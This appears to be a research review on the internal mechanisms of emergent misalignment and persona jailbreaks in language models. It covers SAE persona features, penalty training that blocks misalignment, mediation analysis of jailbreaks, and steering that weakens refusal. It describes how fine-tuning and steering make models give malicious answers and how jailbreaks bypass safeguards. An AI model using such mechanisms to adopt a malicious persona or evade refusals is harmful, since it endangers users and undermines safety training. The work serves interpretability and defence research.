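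Vetter and colleagues checked that the pages were relevant by fine-tuning a model on the top 1,000 pages for each feature. This strengthened 21 of the 23 features, and eight of them were among the 200 features that rose most. They then tested whether such text could make a model malicious. For three of the features, they turned web pages into dialogues by having a language model write a suitable user prompt for each page. GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the pages but kept their content and tone.

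Training on these human-written texts did not produce coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3 27B, and 32.08% of that model's answers were incoherent. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new dialogues, using the same pages only as inspiration. Training Gemma 3 27B on 1,000 of these produced a misalignment rate of 10.42%, with 9.58% of answers incoherent. Dialogues inspired by random web pages produced a rate of 3.96%, so the villainous subject matter contributed. Training the same model on bad professional advice had a much larger effect, with misalignment rates of 25% to 35%.

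The results also transferred between models. Gemma 2 9B reached 10.83%, with 5.00% incoherence, after training on dialogues based on the pages for Gemma 3's "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" feature.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link the assistant's role to a character the model has already learned, rather than teach it a new one. That would explain why the web pages failed. A helpful assistant could easily write a fan page about a villain, so such a page is much weaker evidence about the assistant's own character than a villainous answer to a user's question. However, the new dialogues also contained model-written phrasing, and the study doesn't separate its effect from that of the format. Researchers could separate the two by asking people to write villainous answers to ordinary questions.

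### Blocking the features during training

If fine-tuning spreads malice by strengthening certain features, holding them down should limit the spread. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used steering to select 20 SAE features at layer 20, including both features that rise and features that fall as the model becomes misaligned. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty to the loss:

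total loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ max(0, m)²

For each feature, m is how far its strength has moved from its value in the original model, in the direction linked to misalignment. The penalty is summed over the 20 features, averaged over the answer's tokens, and scaled by λ. For example, if a feature that normally rises with misalignment goes from 2 to 5, m is 3 and the penalty before multiplying by λ is 9. If the feature falls to 1 instead, there is no penalty.

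Misalignment after training on bad financial advice fell from 40% without the penalty to 21% with a moderate one. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized the same 20 features at an intermediate strength while training models on six subjects. On average, misalignment fell by 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points. The models also became 4.14% worse at the task they were being trained on, which was giving bad advice, so they kept this narrow behaviour while losing most of their broader misalignment. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead penalized random features, or those that had changed most, misalignment fell only partly or not at all.

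These results support the idea that the selected features help training on bad advice generalize into malice. They also show that a model can learn to give bad advice without strengthening those features much, so strengthening them may just be the easiest way to learn the task.

Pushing a model away from a persona throughout training may work less well than a penalty that only limits change. Nadaf cites a test by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest the model learned to compensate for the push. The test used only one training run per condition.

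BLOCK-EM's main results came from one pass through the training data. Misalignment gradually returned over further passes, even with strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20, so changes to those layers weren't necessary. As the misaligned model wrote its answers, they then replaced its activations at layer 20 with those of the original model. This eliminated the misalignment, so it must have depended on information already present at that layer.

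When Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their search on this model, they found other features at layer 20 that could steer it towards malice. Penalizing these together with the original 20 kept misalignment lower during longer training. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to use directions that the original 20 didn't cover.

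## What these experiments can establish about cause

The features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized clearly mattered to their model's misalignment, yet with enough training the model became malicious without them. To decide whether such a feature "causes" harmful output, we need to separate four claims:

- **It accompanies harmful output.** The feature tends to be more active when the output is harmful.
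- **It can produce harmful output.** A model gives more harmful answers when researchers strengthen the feature.
- **The model needs it.** A model gives fewer harmful answers when researchers remove the feature and change nothing else.
- **It carries the effect of a jailbreak.** When a real persona prompt makes a model comply, it does so at least partly by changing the feature's strength.

A feature could accompany harmful output, and even be able to produce it, without playing any part in a real jailbreak.

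The toxic persona feature (#10) correlates very strongly with malicious output. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison of fine-tuned models, the change in #10's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its activity on a single test question was enough to classify a model accurately. The comparison somewhat overstates the correlation, because the researchers had picked #10 from features whose activity rose in misaligned models from the same set. The correlation also doesn't establish that #10 causes malicious output, since bad training data could strengthen #10 and make the model malicious by separate routes.

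### Measuring what a feature carries

To test whether a feature carries a jailbreak's effect, researchers can run the same persona prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature set to the value it has when the model reads the request alone:

carried by the feature = C(p, z_p) − C(p, z_q)

The calculation compares the share of harmful requests the model complies with at two strengths of the feature: its strength under the persona prompt, and its strength under the plain request inside that prompt. The prompt is the same in both cases, so any difference in compliance comes from the feature. Statisticians call this mediation analysis.

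In a hypothetical example, a model complies with 5% of plain requests and 60% of the same requests when a persona is added, an increase of 55 percentage points. When researchers reset the feature, the model complies with 45%. The feature therefore accounts for 15 of the 55 points, and the other 40 remain after the reset. If compliance had stayed at 60%, the feature would have accounted for none of the increase, however active it was on the prompt.

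A test like this needs a fair number of requests. With 500 in each condition, the margin of error on the 15 points would be about 6 points either way. With 100, it would be about 14, and the result would be hard to tell from zero.

Researchers could also run the test in reverse, by giving the model the plain request and raising the feature to its level under the persona. The two tests can produce very different results, as Chowdhury and colleagues found when they studied the parts of role-play prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. When they ran prompts containing a scenario but replaced the outputs of three heads with those from the same prompts without the scenario, harmful compliance fell by 56.2 percentage points. Copying the outputs the other way raised it by only 20.5 points. For three heads linked to the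 prompts' closing rules, the fall was 29.5 points and the rise was 1.2.

A component can account for much of a jailbreak's effect and still be almost unable to produce compliance by itself. Steering a persona feature upwards on an ordinary prompt is similar to testing whether that feature alone can produce compliance, so even a very clear steering result doesn't show how much of a jailbreak's effect the feature accounts for.

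The effects of different components can't be added together either. On a set of 32 requests, Chowdhury and colleagues reduced harmful compliance by 40.6 points by replacing the output of one feed-forward module (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and by 34.4 points by replacing a group of heads. Replacing both reduced it by 53.1 points, less than the sum of 75.0. Presumably, either replacement alone was enough to stop the harmful answer for some requests, so those requests counted toward both effects. Similarly, if #10 accounted for 15 points out of 55, the effects of other features, tested one at a time, could still total more than 40.

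### The missing reset experiment

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have reset an SAE persona feature during a persona jailbreak and measured compliance. Wang and colleagues measured feature #10 while GPT-4o read jailbreaks, and they steered it while the model answered ordinary questions, but their paper doesn't appear to report steering it during a jailbreak. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 doesn't mention such a test. A short search of later work also found none, though one may exist.

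Several experiments come close to testing whether a jailbreak works through a single persona feature. Kumar and Ahuja reset individual SAE feature directions under jailbreaks, but they checked only whether the first token of the reply matched a refusal, and the features in their main example did not represent personas. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* moved many SAE features back towards their state without the jailbreak, but did not separate persona features from the rest. Lu and colleagues' capping experiment used real persona jailbreaks and measured harmful answers, and it is good evidence that these jailbreaks work partly by moving a model away from its assistant character. But capping acts on the whole Assistant Axis instead of a single feature, and it doesn't restore the value the axis has under the plain request.

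Chowdhury and colleagues tested personas more directly, using whole activations. They calculated how one part of a role-play prompt changed the average activation just before the reply, then shifted the activations back by a multiple of that amount. The table gives the resulting change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, on requests that they had not used to calculate the shift:

| Change they reversed | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
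|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the persona to the scenario and rules | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Adding the rules to the scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Adding the scenario to the rules | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Adding the rules to the persona and scenario | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |

Reversing the persona's effect by shifting the whole activation did little in three of the four models, so changing one persona feature at the same point might do even less. But in the bottom row, reversing the effect of the closing rules worked well without the persona and hardly at all with it, so the method itself may work poorly on prompts that contain all three parts. The personas were also respectable professionals, and such personas may not activate a feature like #10.

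These shifts also made the models refuse harmless requests. Reversing the scenario's effect raised such refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A reset experiment should therefore also pair the same persona with harmless requests, to test whether the model again distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones or has just become more likely to refuse everything.

### Designing the reset

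The formula doesn't specify where in the text to reset the feature. A plain request has no tokens that match the character description, so it provides no value to copy there, although #10 may well peak on that description. Chowdhury and colleagues avoided this problem by editing only the last few tokens before the reply, which every version of their prompts shares. But a model could then pick up the persona again from the description as it writes. The test is worth running both ways, once at those tokens only and once throughout the description and reply, with the feature held at its average strength on ordinary text.

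Researchers also need to change the feature without disturbing the rest of the activation. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted SAEs into models from four families, so that the models used the SAE's reconstruction. This alone cut the success rate of jailbreaks by up to a factor of five. Many of the attacks were computer-optimized strings of text, so the effect on persona jailbreaks may differ.

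If inserting the SAE alone lowered compliance from 60% to 50% in the invented case, and resetting the feature then lowered it to 45%, the reset would account for only 5 points of the 15-point drop. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the ablation formula given earlier, which changes only the feature's own contribution. Otherwise, they need a control with the SAE in place and no feature reset.

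### Steering beyond the range of real prompts

Most of the evidence that persona features can produce malicious answers comes from steering. One objection is that steering may push a model's activations to values that no prompt would produce, and the model's behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use.

Adding a large vector along one feature's direction can also activate other features unintentionally. If another feature's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with #10's, adding a vector of length 40 along #10 also adds 0.3 × 40 = 12 along that other direction. This is close to the length of a typical active feature, which is about 12.5 on the same scale by the earlier rough estimate.

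Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied such effects with 300 features in each of four models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan measured how consistently steering changed the model's predictions across contexts, and how many features it disturbed in a later layer relative to the size of its effect. Some features steered more cleanly than others, and measurements taken before any steering, such as how close a feature's direction was to those of other features, partly predicted which ones. Duan didn't choose features that represent characters, so we don't know how cleanly #10 steers, but OpenAI could run the same measurements on it.

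The best way to answer the objection would be to raise feature #10 only as far as real persona jailbreaks raise it, and see whether the answers still become malicious. Wang and colleagues tried strengths as low as 0.05 of a typical activation, but they don't appear to compare any of these strengths with the feature's strength during real jailbreaks.

Other experiments don't depend on strong steering. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen removed only activity that fine-tuning had produced, and the models became less malicious. Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing persona directions during training. These studies used other models and other features or directions, so they can't show that a normal level of #10 is enough to make GPT-4o malicious. But they make it unlikely that persona features matter only under extreme steering.

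### Random features and refusal

A random push can also disrupt refusal. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen3 chat models and steered with a feature linked to refusal. As a control, they steered with a random feature. These are the shares of harmful requests that Qwen3-4B refused:

| | XSTest, a standard refusal benchmark | A mixture of other test sets |
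|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.5% | 76.0% |
| Refusal feature | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Random feature | 2.3% | 1.2% |

The random feature nearly eliminated refusals, although it presumably had nothing to do with harm or character. However, He and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", so a model that wrote nonsense would have a refusal rate near zero without complying with any request. They don't explain how they chose the random feature or how many they tried. Steering too strongly with the refusal feature also made refusals disappear, which suggests that some of the low refusal rates reflect damage to the model.

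Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering with directions learned from harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. They report that *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025) found the same for random directions and SAE features.

Random steering affects the misalignment score much less than it affects refusal. Random features caused very little misalignment in three of Vetter and colleagues' models, and random directions caused little or none in the experiments by Nadaf and by Drake and Eberstadt. A likely reason is that many kinds of disturbance can stop a model from refusing, but few will make it give fluent, harmful advice, such as suggesting a bank robbery to someone who is short of money.

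The controls therefore support the claim that persona features can produce malice, but not that they produce compliance. Strengthening any feature might damage the model enough to stop it refusing, so if strengthening #10 had that effect, it would be weak evidence of a role in jailbreaks unless random features of the same size left refusal intact. Resetting the feature during a jailbreak is less open to this objection, because damage is more likely to remove a clear refusal than to restore one. Graders would still need to check that the answers were coherent, because incoherent answers aren't harmful either.

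A single random feature is also a lenient comparison for a feature that researchers picked as the best of many. Suppose that 1,000 features have no effect, that each gets 44 graded answers, and that the grader wrongly marks 1% of answers as malicious. The luckiest feature would probably still have about four answers marked malicious, or 9%. Luck can't explain the result for #10, whose effect was much larger and appeared whether researchers added the feature or subtracted it, but it could affect the results for weaker features.

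Chowdhury and colleagues guarded against this by choosing layers, heads and settings on one set of requests and testing them on others. They also tested random groups of the same number of heads from the same layers, and these did not reproduce the main reductions in harmful compliance. A study of persona features could use both checks by searching through equal numbers of SAE features and random directions, then testing the best of each on new questions.

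### How ablation can understate a cause

Ablation can make a cause look less important than it is, because other features may compensate. Suppose that a model has two features, A and B, and either is enough to make an answer malicious:

| Features removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Malicious |
| A | Malicious |
| B | Malicious |
| A and B | Harmless |

If either of two features, A or B, can produce harmful output, researchers who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Both features might be active from the start, or B might become active only once A is removed, as seems to happen with the dormant refusal features. Later layers may also partly rebuild what researchers removed from an earlier one.

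There is some evidence that emergent misalignment can arise in several ways. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a direction calculated as a difference between average activations in one misaligned model. Removing this direction significantly reduced misalignment in every misaligned model the researchers tested. They could also cause misalignment by training a single small adapter (a set of added weights), which acts much like a steering vector. Yet the directions of such adapters had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the removed direction. So a direction that can cause misalignment may have almost nothing in common with one that misaligned models rely on, although both could still affect the same process in later layers.

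Other features can compensate when a persona feature is reset, so a reset that changes nothing doesn't prove that the feature was irrelevant to a jailbreak. In the experiments on persona and refusal directions, suppressing the persona direction alone had almost no effect, but it helped a great deal once the researchers also amplified refusal. A thorough study would reset persona features both separately and together, then look for features that had become more active in response and reset those too. It would also need to reset random groups of equally active features as a control, since changing many features at once is more likely to disturb the model.

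Ablation can also make a feature's causal role look larger than it is. The assistant persona feature (#-1) is slightly active through much of an ordinary reply, so later layers may depend on it for reasons unrelated to safety. If researchers set it to zero and the model started giving harmful answers, the cause might be a general disruption of the model's processing. That is another reason to reset a feature to a normal value instead of removing it.

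### SAE features compared with simpler directions

Researchers can find directions that control malicious behaviour without an SAE, by comparing average activations. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Nadaf, and Drake and Eberstadt all used this method, which takes far less computing than training an SAE with millions of features. All three studies included random controls.

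The evidence on SAEs for steering in general is mixed. *AxBench*, a 2025 comparison of steering methods by Wu, Arora and colleagues, has the subtitle "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Wang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov suggesting that SAEs may be competitive if researchers select features better. In defences against jailbreaks, steering with carefully chosen SAE features usually did less damage than steering with a difference in full activations, which gives that view some support.

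Wang and colleagues write that SAEs helped them make progress faster than simpler approaches did. This is their impression from the work, not the result of a controlled comparison, but it fits what SAEs are good at. To calculate an average difference, researchers must first decide which two groups to compare. With an SAE, OpenAI got a list of candidate features that included sarcasm and fiction as well as toxic characters, and these turned out to have different effects. Researchers can also measure the same feature in a misaligned model, a jailbreak prompt and a web page. That makes SAEs useful for suggesting possible explanations, even if a simpler direction would change the behaviour just as well.

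A large enough set of random directions might also work as well as a trained dictionary. Arditi and Chen's search ranked features by their cosine with the change that fine-tuning caused, so we can roughly estimate how random directions would score. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 numbers, so a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given vector. Among 131,072 random directions, the size of their dictionary, the highest cosine would be about 0.07. Their ten Llama features had higher cosines, from 0.079 to 0.134.

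The best of these features therefore score well above what a random dictionary would produce, while the weakest scores only slightly above it. Even this comparison may favor the SAE, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random directions drawn to match that pattern would score higher. The later steering and ablation tests don't depend on the cosine. But Vetter and colleagues drew their random features from within the SAEs, so their control tests the choice of feature, not the value of the dictionary. A better test would put random directions through the whole procedure, including labelling, and count how many "persona features" came out. Some probably would, since the passages that score highest on any direction are likely to have something in common.

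### The models behind the evidence

The four claims rest on different sets of models:

| Claim | SAE persona features | Persona directions and whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanies harmful output or persona jailbreaks | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Can produce malicious answers | GPT-4o and open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-14B and 32B |
| The model needs it | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B and 32B |
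| Carries the effect of a persona jailbreak | None found | Partial tests in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Falcon-Mamba |

GPT-4o is the only commercial model in the table, and only OpenAI could study it this way, because the work requires access to its activations. None of these models was among the most capable in October 2026, and most are far smaller than the leading ones. A larger model might represent characters in finer detail, or keep track of how harmful a request is more reliably while playing a role, but we can't tell from these experiments.

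The evidence on reasoning models is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues found references to bad characters in o3-mini's written reasoning, but they report no SAE features for that model. Chowdhury and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B mainly with its written reasoning turned off. A model that reasons before it answers could recognize a persona jailbreak and drop the character, or its reasoning could help it settle into the role. Persona features might behave quite differently in these two cases.

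Wang and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of the studies of misaligned models. They compared GPT-4o before and after a short round of fine-tuning on narrow data, and the misbehaviour was known and easy for a grader to detect. They expect that longer and broader training might change a model's internal representations enough to require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn a single dictionary for two models.

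Outside researchers could run the missing reset experiment without OpenAI. He et al. trained SAEs for every layer of the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and they plan to release the SAEs and code. Anyone running the experiment would first have to find persona features in these models and a persona jailbreak that reliably changes the models' answers.
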